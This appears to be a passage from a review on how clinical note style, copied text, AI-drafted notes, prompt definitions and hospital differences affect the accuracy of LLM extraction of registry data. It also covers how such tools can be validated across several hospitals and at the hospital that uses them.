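Cahoon and colleagues cite an earlier count of 23,630 hospital progress notes in which clinicians had typed only 18% of the text, copied 46% and taken 36% from templates. If copied and templated text made models less accurate, the same model would have different accuracy at two hospitals with different copying habits.

The TRACE method deletes template text from clinical notes and keeps only the earliest copy of any copied passage. It finds this text using logs from the record system Epic, which show the templates and earlier notes a clinician drew on. It also looks for any sentence or paragraph of at least 50 characters that appears in the notes of more than five patients, or more than once in one patient's notes. In a random sample of 1,000 Stanford patients, TRACE removed 47% of the text. Two doctors reviewed samples of the removed text without knowing its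 source, and attributed at most 6.6% of it to the notes' authors.

Without this text, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstracted the liver transplant and delivery records about as accurately as before, though the notes were 24% shorter for the 276 transplant patients and 31% shorter for the 100 deliveries. The 95% intervals for the change in average F1 were −0.005 to +0.013 for transplants and −0.023 to +0.004 for deliveries, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. Even among the quarter of patients who lost the most text, average F1 changed by only +0.011 for transplants and −0.017 for deliveries. Deleting random passages of the same length did more harm, so the text TRACE picked out had less information than average.

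An average over many facts can hide the ones for which copying matters. The 13 liver facts were all other illnesses that a patient might have for years, so an old copy is usually still right. Copied text is more dangerous for facts that change. If a doctor writes "started antibiotics yesterday" and colleagues copy the sentence into the next three days' notes, the record supports four different start dates, only one of which is right. In the Portland intensive care unit, 58 of the errors in residents' copied text were outdated statements like this. TRACE might help with dates because it would keep only the earliest copy, which has the right one, but Cahoon and colleagues did not report testing this.

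Removing repeated text can also delete information needed for abstraction. The sentence "All regional lymph nodes are negative for metastatic carcinoma" could appear in thousands of synoptic reports, and TRACE's frequency rule would then treat it as template text and delete the patient's nodal status. Cahoon and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with tick-box findings from physical examinations. Their results come from clinical notes, so they may not apply to a registry that reads synoptic pathology reports.

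### Notes written by AI

Many hospitals now use AI to draft notes and summaries, so documentation style can change within months of a purchase, and at different times in different hospitals. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how this affects other models that read the record. They used 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, which predates such tools and so contains no AI text.

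A model summarised each patient's earlier notes, and the researchers inserted these summaries among the real notes so that they made up 5% to 50% of the record. Seven open models then read the record and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. For comparison, the researchers inserted the same amount of either copied human text or boilerplate at the same points.

The copied text and the boilerplate had little effect, in line with the TRACE results. The AI summaries did some harm. When they were a quarter of the record, word overlap with the doctor's own account was 0.7 to 1.1 points out of 100 lower than with copied text for all seven models. When they were half of the record, the main reader's accounts scored 0.4 to 0.5 points lower on a five-point scale when another model rated their accuracy. The loss in quality is about half the difference between two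 runs on the same record, so nobody would notice it in a single patient.

A further control showed that AI wording did not cause the harm. Liu and colleagues had the model paraphrase the copied notes, and overlap changed by no more than 0.07 points, which is consistent with no effect. The harm therefore came from the content of the summaries. With the summaries in the record, the readers wrote longer accounts with more statements that the doctor's version lacked, but the share of statements that contradicted the doctor barely rose. An abstraction model that looks up single facts might perform just as well with the summaries, though the study did not test extraction.

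Their other experiment is more relevant to registrars, because AI tools sometimes record a diagnosis as a possibility when the doctor would have left it out. The researchers had a model rephrase a passage from a note and then add a diagnosis that was not in the patient's record, worded as "possible" or "not excluded". The comparison record had the same rephrased passage without the added diagnosis. The main reader mentioned the added diagnosis in 25% of its accounts when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it seldom does. For five other readers, the rates ranged from 6% to 31% in the first case and from 3% to 24% in the second. Standard quality scores hardly changed, so routine monitoring would have missed the problem.

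The two readers with the highest accuracy ratings repeated the diagnosis most often, so a better model may give no protection. The readers were arguably doing their job, since they were told to hedge whatever the notes hedged and almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility. A clinician who checked 24 of the additions thought that only 14 were unsupported by the record. Uncertainty is harder to record on an abstraction form than in prose, because many fields accept only yes or no and someone has to decide which to enter for a "possible" diagnosis.

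### Written definitions in the prompt

In *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports*, Wihl, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2025) kept the reports the same and changed only the models' instructions. The models labelled each of ten findings, such as a bleed, a blocked artery or an infarct (tissue killed by lack of blood), as present or absent in German reports from a university hospital in Munich. They did this once with a short prompt and once with the guideline the human annotators had followed.

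On 100 consecutive reports, the guideline raised GPT-4o's precision from 0.83 to 0.95, while recall stayed at 0.98. The published figures imply that its false yes answers fell from 19 to 5, and half of the 14 it no longer made were about infarcts. These are translated examples of answers that changed from yes to no:

| Report text | Finding | Rule in the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| "Calcified plaques at the carotid bulb bilaterally" | Narrowed artery | Plaques alone don't count as narrowing |
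| "Old partial infarction of the right MCA territory" | Infarct | Only new infarcts count |
| "Bilateral ICA pseudoaneurysms" | Aneurysm | Only true aneurysms inside the skull count |

GPT-4o read all of these reports correctly but lacked the hospital's definitions. Its original answer would have been correct for a registry that counted old infarcts. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of different rules for the correct answer, the one type of shift between hospitals that statistical adjustment cannot repair. The gain measures agreement with Munich's rules, because the annotators used the same guideline to prepare the reference standard. A hospital that copied the guideline but had different rules could get worse results.

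The size of the gain is uncertain. When the researchers set GPT-4o to give nearly the same output every time, precision rose from 0.86 to 0.93, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 0.78 to 0.86 on a separate set of 200 reports, but the researchers had written part of the guideline from disagreements about those reports, which probably inflated the result. The paper gives conflicting figures for Llama on the 100 consecutive reports.

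Two people labelled the 200 reports independently and disagreed on 80 of 2,000 answers. Carelessness explained 54 of the disagreements, and unclear instructions explained the other 26. The team then added rules to the guideline for the unclear cases, many of which nobody had foreseen. A community hospital could easily do the same with its own reports, though it would take two people some days.

Definitions did not solve the problem of hedged findings. The researchers left out 14 of the 1,000 answers, those for which the report did not favour either answer. When they asked GPT-4o to grade every finding on a five-step scale from certainly absent to certainly present, it was right on 91% of the definite findings but only 7 of the 20 uncertain ones.

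Shortening the rules can undo some of the benefit. In *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (Dogan, Yu and Peng, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini extracted facts about patients' work, home life and use of tobacco, alcohol and drugs. Its F1 on 30 notes was 0.806 with the annotators' full guidelines in the prompt and 0.744 with a model-written summary of them, which had dropped details such as the special rule for recording employment status. Thirty notes is a small sample, but Wong and colleagues also relied on model-written summaries of the cancer rules at Providence. A hospital that does this should have a registrar check what the summary leaves out.

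Examples also helped, up to a point. On the same 30 notes, o4-mini's F1 rose from 0.786 with no examples to 0.881 with 50, then fell to 0.756 with 100. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, sometimes reported facts from the examples as if they were about the patient.

Dogan and colleagues also reviewed 78 of o4-mini's errors and attributed 23 of them to the answer key or the scoring. In one, the model and the key differed on whether living with a fiancé counts as living with family or with others. Some of the remaining errors came from wording. The model recorded homelessness when a note used the word "homeless" but missed it when a note used phrases such as "on the streets".

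### Two observational analyses

Other researchers have compared unedited texts that already differed in style. Their results are observational, so an apparent effect of style may be due to something else about the texts.

In *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained a RoBERTa model to find medical decisions in MIMIC-III discharge summaries. RoBERTa is older and much smaller than today's prompted models. They grouped the decisions by their share of common words such as "the" and "if", which is low in clipped notes and high in full sentences. The model found 58% of the decisions in the most clipped group and 24% in the most narrative group. This pattern remained after they adjusted for the type of decision, but the apparent effects of hedging and of words such as "not" did not.

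Most of the 34-point gap came from strict scoring, which counted a passage as found only if the model marked exactly the same words as the annotators. When the researchers accepted a substantial overlap, the gap shrank to 12 points. The lower figure is the better guide for abstraction, where the output is a code and the exact words don't matter. The experiment tested only one small trained model on 53 discharge summaries, so it is weak evidence of how a current prompted model would do.

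Documentation style can also affect which passages a language model receives. Software often selects the ones that seem relevant first, as in the Stanford breast cancer study, and the model receives only those. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Mikkelsen, 2026) compared 12 configurations of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and look for the closest match to a query. Each configuration searched three collections of 500 documents: sample medical transcriptions, published case reports and notes written by a model. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct document, so 1 is perfect and always ranking the correct document second gives 0.5.

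For short keyword queries, the model that did best on the transcriptions scored 0.77 on them and 0.46 on the case reports. BM25, an old word-matching method, scored 0.69 on the transcriptions and 0.88 on the case reports. A hospital that chose its search software from a published ranking could therefore choose badly.

Mikkelsen's headline comparison is weaker. Context explained 49.0% of the variation in scores and the choice of model 47.6%, but context included how the query was phrased, which is unrelated to documentation. The collection alone accounted for 24.6%, and the model alone for 40.8%. These shares also depend on what the test includes. Several models did very badly, which raises the share due to the model, and one collection was artificial. All the queries came from the documents, and none of the documents came directly from a hospital's system.

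### Which features matter, and what edits leave out

These effects are on different scales, so ranking them takes some judgement. For a recent model, definitions probably matter most, because a wrong one produces the same error in every patient it applies to. Ambiguous wording comes second, since even a good definition leaves some of it unresolved, and facts that the model has to assemble from many free-text entries come third. Common abbreviations, missing units, the order of items and copied boilerplate had small effects on strong models. Local shorthand may rank higher, but none of these experiments tested it on abstraction with a strong model. Models newer than GPT-5 might also lose less performance on comparing and counting.

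The ranking covers only changes that researchers can make by editing, and most edits are designed to keep the answer in the text. At a real hospital, the answer may be missing. If only the surgeon's note records that a tumour has grown into the small intestine, rewording the pathology report won't add that fact. A useful experiment would delete the fact and check whether the model enters "unknown" or invents a value. Chow and colleagues' software sometimes invented values when Atlas reports omitted an item.

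The edited text in the extraction experiments above is also free of the misspelt words, lost columns and stray symbols that software introduces when it reads faxed pages. A related task suggests how much such errors could matter. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a prompt for extracting facts from consultations between doctors and patients. The prompt left serious problems in 6% to 10% of scripted transcripts, but in 19 of 57 transcripts of recorded speech (33%), which contained speech-recognition errors and conversational filler. Adding four rules, including one against ever turning a garbled remark into a confident fact, cut the number to 13, and later changes cut it to 4. Changing the prompt therefore fixed some of the problems, but only after the researchers had tested it on messy text.

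Care split between hospitals is harder to imitate, because each of these datasets contains only one institution's records of a patient. None of these teams tried starting with a complete record from a cancer centre and a local hospital, removing every document from one of them, and having the model abstract the rest. That would show how many of the model's errors on community hospital records come from documents the hospital never receives.

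## What a study with several hospitals can establish

A hospital choosing software needs to know how well it will work on real records, where every cause of error acts at once. Testing the software on records from several hospitals comes closer to showing this than editing records to isolate one cause. How much a buyer can learn from such a test depends on how many hospitals took part and whether any of them also supplied records for building the model.

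### Pooling, moving and leaving out

Suppose ten hospitals each label 200 pathology reports for training and testing a model. The simplest plan is to pool all 2,000, shuffle them and set aside a fifth for testing. Every hospital then has reports in both the training and test sets, so the score predicts how the model will do on more reports from the same ten hospitals, but is weak evidence of how it will do at an eleventh. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* that randomly splitting a large dataset produces two parts that differ only by chance, and that researchers often wrongly call this external validation.

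Researchers can also build a model at one hospital and test it at another. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (2026) describes a model for two academic hospitals in Amsterdam, which belong to one organisation but used separate record systems for most of the study period. The researchers trained a version at each hospital and tested it at the other. They don't count this as formal external validation, because both hospitals are part of the same health system. If a model scores lower at the second hospital, a single test also leaves the cause uncertain, since either hospital could be the unusual one.

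In the third design, researchers train a model on nine hospitals, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until every hospital has been the test hospital once. Debray and colleagues call this internal-external cross-validation. It gives ten scores, each from a hospital that contributed nothing to the model being tested, and their spread shows how much performance depends on the hospital. The drawback is that nobody has tested the final model, which is trained on all ten hospitals, so the scores evaluate only the method used to build it.

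Models often score lower at hospitals left out of training, but not always. In *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM for multivariate healthcare* (2026), models that forecast intensive care measurements had errors 8% to 13% larger at left-out hospitals than on the standard test. The most accurate model's errors grew the most, though it still ranked first. *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion of rs-fMRI and sMRI Derivatives* (2026), a study of brain scans for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, found almost no change. Accuracy was 74.8% when researchers mixed seven sites at random and averaged 74.9% when they left out each site in turn. Neither study used text, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to abstraction.

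For a prompted model, the equivalent would be to write a prompt from nine hospitals' reports, test it at the tenth, and repeat this with a new prompt until each hospital has been the test site. But people who have read a hospital's reports while writing one prompt can't forget them when that hospital becomes the test site. Researchers can instead set several hospitals aside before anyone starts writing the prompt, run the finished prompt once at each, and publish every score. The Boston team's symptom prompt came close to this when it was run unchanged at 21 Indiana emergency departments, but the researchers reported only one combined score.

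### Multi-hospital data and external validation

Two reviews of cancer studies seem to disagree about how often researchers test across hospitals. *Large Language Model Applications for Health Information Extraction in Oncology* (Chen, Alnassar and colleagues, 2025) found that 18 of 24 studies used data from more than one institution. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer pathology reports* (Shankar, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of nine studies did external validation.

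The reviews cover different cancers and periods, but they disagree mostly because they counted different things. Chen, Alnassar and colleagues looked at where the data came from. Shankar and colleagues looked at whether the test data came from an institution not involved in training. They classed one of their nine studies, which used 351 reports from four Calgary hospitals, as internal validation because it pooled the reports and the hospitals shared a health system. A reader who saw only the number of hospitals could mistake it for a test of generalisation.

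The only external validation was also small. Researchers at UT Southwestern in Texas developed their prompts mainly on kidney cancer reports, then ran them on 53 breast cancer reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas. The extracted results for three biomarkers agreed with the Atlas's tables 89% of the time. With so few reports, the margin of error could be as much as eight points either way, and the Atlas is a research collection, so the result is weak evidence about any particular hospital.

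Chen, Alnassar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion despite their higher count, and call for tests on held-out external patients. Their search ended in June 2024, and 18 of the 24 studies used BERT or a closely related model, so the review provides little evidence about current prompted models.

A study described as single-centre can include reports from many hospitals. *Who labels best* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,923 CT reports about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The paper describes the study as single-centre, but the reports came from a radiology service that covered 14 regional hospitals, and 138 radiologists wrote them using the same template. The test therefore covered many hospitals and authors but hardly any variety of layout, so the results would be of little use to a hospital with its own template.

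### A thousand reports from five hospitals

Reports from one hospital resemble each other. If a model misreads one pathologist's template, it will probably misread the next report on that template too, so the second error adds less information than an error somewhere else would. Statisticians call this clustering. They measure it with the intra-hospital correlation, ρ, which here is the share of the variation in whether answers are right that lies between hospitals. If each hospital supplies m reports, the design effect is

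1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and dividing the number of reports by it gives the number of independent reports that would carry the same information.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate and ρ is 0.05. With 1,000 reports from five hospitals, m is 200 and the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The 1,000 reports are worth about 91 independent ones, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 91) = 6.2 points.

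| Test set | Design effect | Equivalent independent reports | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reports, clustering ignored | 1 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 reports from 20 hospitals | 3.45 | 290 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 reports from 5 hospitals | 10.95 | 91 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 reports from 5 hospitals | 100.95 | 99 | 5.9 |

Ignoring clustering would give a margin of error of 1.9 points, when the true margin is more than three times as wide. Collecting ten times as many reports from the same five hospitals would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent reports can never exceed the number of hospitals divided by ρ, a limit of 100 here. Labelling reports from more hospitals is a better use of effort. The research dataset MIMIC-III has 38,597 patients, all from one hospital.

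The value of 0.05 for ρ is an assumption, and quite a pessimistic one. At 90% accuracy, it means that hospitals' true scores have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. If the standard deviation were 3 points, ρ would be 0.01, the 1,000 reports from five hospitals would give as much information as about 330 independent reports, and the margin would be 3.2 points. Researchers can estimate ρ only from separate scores for each hospital, which most of the multi-hospital studies so far have not published. Estimating it from just five hospitals adds uncertainty, which would widen the margin from 6.2 points to nearly 9 with ρ at 0.05.

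Errors can also cluster within a report. Fink and colleagues scored 14 fields per report, and a badly written report can cause errors in several of them. They calculated confidence intervals by randomly resampling whole reports 1,000 times, which accounts for clustering within reports but not within hospitals. Their intervals, typically a point or two wide, apply to further reports from the same radiology service.

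### Predicting the score at a new hospital

A buyer can use a published average and its margin of error to judge how well a model does across hospitals in general, but the model's score at the buyer's own hospital could be far from that average.

Suppose researchers run a model at eight hospitals, with enough records at each that chance has little effect on the individual scores. The mean is 88% and the standard deviation between hospitals is 3 points. For eight hospitals the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.36, a little larger than the usual 1.96 because the spread is itself an estimate. The interval for the mean is

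88 ± 2.36 × 3 / √8, or 85.5% to 90.5%.

The interval for the score at one new hospital, which statisticians call a prediction interval, is

88 ± 2.36 × 3 × √(1 + 1/8), or about 80% to 96%.

The interval for a new hospital is three times as wide as the interval for the mean because it includes the spread between hospitals as well as the uncertainty in the mean. Adding hospitals would narrow the interval for the mean much more than the one for a new hospital, because it would give a better estimate of the spread without reducing it. With 30 hospitals and the same spread, the interval for the mean would be 86.9% to 89.1%, but a new hospital could still score from 82% to 94%.

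Based on the same figures, a new hospital has about a one in five chance of falling below a buyer's minimum of 85%, even though the mean is 88% and its whole confidence interval is above 85%.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that was tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63, not much better than guessing, to 0.87. A team that tested the model in only one of those groups could have published either a good result or a poor one. Van Calster and colleagues therefore call any single external validation a "snapshot". They also question journals' demand that every new model come with an external validation, since researchers might look for a hospital that gives a good result.

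Predicting death consistently is harder than reading a stage from a report, so abstraction scores probably vary less. The method applies equally well to both tasks.

### Why two academic centres are not enough

A prediction interval assumes that the new hospital is of the same kind as those in the study. If all eight were academic, the 80% to 96% is a prediction for a ninth academic hospital. No formula can extend it to a community hospital, because the study has no data on how much scores differ between the two kinds.

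Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that tested models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries, divided into specialist oncology centres and others. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at the oncology centres and 10% at the others. Every model had a higher AUC at the oncology centres (0.90 to 0.95) than at the others (0.85 to 0.93). Even among oncology centres in one country, Italy, the distributions of patients' ages and tumour sizes differed.

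Results from two academic centres, such as the two in the heart registry study, can differ without showing how a community hospital's results would differ from both. If the two centres' results are similar, the reason may be something that only academic hospitals share, such as notes written by residents or a department that uses the latest reporting forms.

A study that compares one academic hospital with one community hospital can't reliably separate the effect of hospital type from other differences between the two. Suppose a model scores 91% at the academic hospital and 85% at the community one. If scores at hospitals of the same type vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap between two such hospitals chosen at random has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, and will exceed 6 points about one time in six. The 6-point gap could therefore easily have nothing to do with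 hospital type.

Researchers need several hospitals of each type to measure the difference between types. With the same 3-point spread, the margin of error on that difference would be about 5.2 points with four hospitals of each type and 3.2 points with eight. The number of records at each hospital matters much less once it reaches a few hundred.

### Separating the hospital from the abstractor

Hospitals in a study often differ in how researchers collected their data, as well as in the records themselves. The heart registry study used a different national registry at each of its two centres. A gap in model performance between the centres could come from the hospitals or from the registries' questions, and researchers can't separate the two from the data. The same problem arises if one hospital's reports date from 2015 and the other's from 2025, or if different people prepared the reference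 standard at each.

Differences in how clinicians record data can look like differences between patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals examined 2,407 women with an ovarian tumour. The share of women recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from almost none to about 20%, depending on the clinician. Differences between clinicians accounted for about a fifth of the variation in that field, and a later survey found that clinicians disagreed on what counted as hormonal therapy.

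Researchers can separate the hospital from the abstractor by having each abstractor label a sample from each hospital. In this invented example, a model's accuracy depends on whose answers serve as the reference:

| | Registrar 1's answers | Registrar 2's answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A's reports** | 92% | 87% |
| **Hospital B's reports** | 91% | 86% |

If each registrar had labelled only reports from their own hospital, the study would have shown 92% at Hospital A and 86% at Hospital B. In the full table, 5 points of that 6-point gap come from differences between the registrars and 1 from differences between the hospitals. Privacy rules may stop a registrar from reading another hospital's records, but de-identified reports would be enough. The sample need not be large, because both registrars label the same reports.

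Dates are easier to handle because researchers can choose reports from the same years at every hospital. They can't match record systems this way if academic and community hospitals buy them from different vendors.

### Scores for each hospital and field

An average across hospitals can hide poor performance at one of them. A model that scores 93% at four hospitals and 78% at a fifth averages 90%. Staff at the fifth hospital, and at hospitals like it, would want to know about the lower score. Each hospital's score is also easier to interpret alongside its numbers of synoptic and narrative reports, since the mix alone can change the score by several points.

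Accuracy also varies by field. In a Seoul study that Shankar and colleagues include, GPT-3.5 averaged 87.7% on breast cancer records, but its accuracy on single fields ranged from 47.6% to 98.2%. Some external validations cover only a few of the fields that a model extracts. Rajaganapathy and colleagues tested their Mayo Clinic model on 40 outside notes that other researchers had labelled. Only 4 of the model's 22 fields had corresponding labels: tumour type, site, side of the body, and procedure. The outside documents were also progress notes, while the model had learned from pathology reports. The test doesn't show how accurately the model would extract the other 18 fields elsewhere, including some of the harder ones for a registry.

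A study that scores 20 fields at five hospitals produces 100 scores. Even if the model were equally good everywhere, about five of them would fall outside their expected 95% range by chance. A score of 90% accuracy on 200 reports has a margin of error of about 4 points. One poor score is therefore a reason to look at the reports behind it. Poor scores for the same field at all the community hospitals would be much stronger evidence of a real problem.

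### Reporting and bias checklists

Two published tools help readers find out whether a study has these weaknesses. TRIPOD-LLM is a list of what researchers should report when they develop or test a language model in medicine. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, set out 19 main items and 50 smaller ones. Several bear directly on studies with more than one hospital:

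| What researchers should report | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Dates, sample size and patients' characteristics for each data source or setting | Whether the hospitals differ in period or case mix |
| Whether they prepared and checked the text in a similar way across institutions | Whether one hospital's text came from scans or had headings removed |
| The annotators' instructions, background, number and agreement | Whether a gap could come from the reference standard |
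| The data they used to develop the prompts | Whether the test hospital's reports shaped the prompt |
| The model's name and version, and for closed models the date of use | Whether another hospital could repeat the test |

The item on results only requires researchers to report performance on measures they chose in advance. A team could follow the whole list, describe every hospital in detail, and still publish a single pooled score. An older companion list, TRIPOD-Cluster, covers how much performance varies between hospitals or studies. Debray and colleagues wrote it for prediction models built or tested on data from several of them. A study of abstraction across hospitals should follow both lists.

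*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging published studies. It contains 16 questions about how the researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The evaluation questions include whether the patients chosen made the dataset representative, whether the researchers defined and assessed the outcome in a similar way for everyone, whether the sample was large enough, and whether training data leaked into the test. Another covers test sets in which researchers have adjusted the frequency of a rare condition.

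Assessors rate a study's risk of bias and its applicability separately. Bias is systematic error in the score, and applicability is whether the study's patients, setting and definitions match the assessor's purpose. A careful test at two academic hospitals can have a low risk of bias and still apply poorly to a community hospital. In their breast cancer review, Shankar and colleagues rated five of the nine studies at low risk throughout, and all five had only internal tests. Their scores are therefore probably right for the hospitals that produced them.

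Both tools fit abstraction imperfectly. Moons and colleagues designed PROBAST+AI for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. One of its questions is whether people determined the outcome without knowing the information the model used, which is impossible in abstraction because the registrar and the model read the same text. A more useful question is whether the abstractors knew the model's answers. Shankar and colleagues found one study that would fail this test because GPT-4o's answers helped to form the reference standard for GPT-4o.

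The tools also define external validation differently. Moons and colleagues define it as a test on patients whose data played no part in development, which could include new patients at the same hospital. Shankar and colleagues require the test to take place at a new institution. A claim of external validation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the patients came from.

Ratings also depend on the assessors. Chen, Alnassar and colleagues used a different bias tool on their 24 studies, and the two assessors agreed only moderately (kappa 0.43).

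### Testing at the hospital that will use the model

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that effort spent on external validation would be better spent having every hospital test a model before use and again at regular intervals. They argue that researchers choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals where the model will run. Good results at a few hospitals also can't guarantee good results at the next one.

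In their procedure, the hospital tests the model in two stages before it goes live. It first runs the model on past records, then in "silent mode", where it records the answers without acting on them and compares them with what turned out to be true. The hospital can also use the silent-mode data to adjust the model. Silent mode suits abstraction unusually well because registrars already code the same cases, so the hospital can compare the model's answers with their entries.

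A modest local test is quite informative. If a model is right on 90 of 100 randomly chosen local records, the 95% interval for its accuracy there is 83% to 94%. This is narrower than the 80% to 96% that the eight-hospital study gave for a new hospital, and it doesn't require assuming that the hospital resembles the others. If the hospital is of the same type as the eight, a buyer can also combine the two results, weighting each by its precision, to get an estimate of 89% with an interval of about 85% to 93%.

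A hundred records are too few to estimate recall precisely for an uncommon finding, or to detect a gradual decline in accuracy through repeated tests. If 5% of patients have cancer in their lymph nodes, the sample will contain about five of them, and a model that finds all five could still have a true recall as low as 57%. To reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, a hospital would need nearly 700 records in each of the two tests it compared.

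Local testing works less well for choosing between products. Suppose five products are all 90% accurate, and a hospital tests each on the same 100 records. The best of the five will score about 93% by luck, or a little less if they tend to make errors on the same records. Multi-hospital studies can narrow the choice beforehand and show which fields and report types need the closest checking.

The argument against one model for every hospital is also weaker for abstraction than for prediction. Youssef and colleagues say they would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because care differs so much between them. But whether a pathology report mentions cancer in the lymph nodes doesn't depend on how a hospital runs its wards. A model that reads such reports equally well everywhere is therefore a sensible goal, although hospitals will still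 differ in their local rules and in which facts their reports omit.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) argues that validation should match the intended use. A hospital that adapts a model for itself mainly needs tests on its own patients and over time, while tests at other institutions matter most for anyone who claims the model will work elsewhere. By this standard, a vendor that sells abstraction software to every kind of hospital should have results from every kind.

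Many hospitals don't do local tests. In a study led by Paige Nong, 61% of American hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals in health systems, and those with more money and technical expertise, evaluated their models more often. A later government survey, ASTP (2025), found that most hospitals checked some of their predictive models but fewer checked all or most of them. In the same survey, 86% of hospitals in health systems used such models, compared with 37% of independent hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI*. These figures cover risk-prediction tools, not abstraction software, but a small independent hospital would probably face the same shortage of staff for either.

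Abstracting 100 cancer cases afresh, at three hours each, would take one registrar nearly two months. A hospital with a registry could reduce this work by running the model on past cases and having the registrar re-read only those where the model and the registry disagree. If 90 of 100 match, the registrar re-reads ten. This method misses any case where both made the same mistake, so it slightly overstates the model's accuracy, but it also shows how many of the model's apparent errors were errors in the registry.

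Vendors could combine these local tests into the multi-hospital study that buyers lack. If every client scored the same fields in the same way, the vendor could publish each hospital's results with its type, size and mix of reports. The vendor would have to include every client, because otherwise it could leave out the hospitals where its software did badly.
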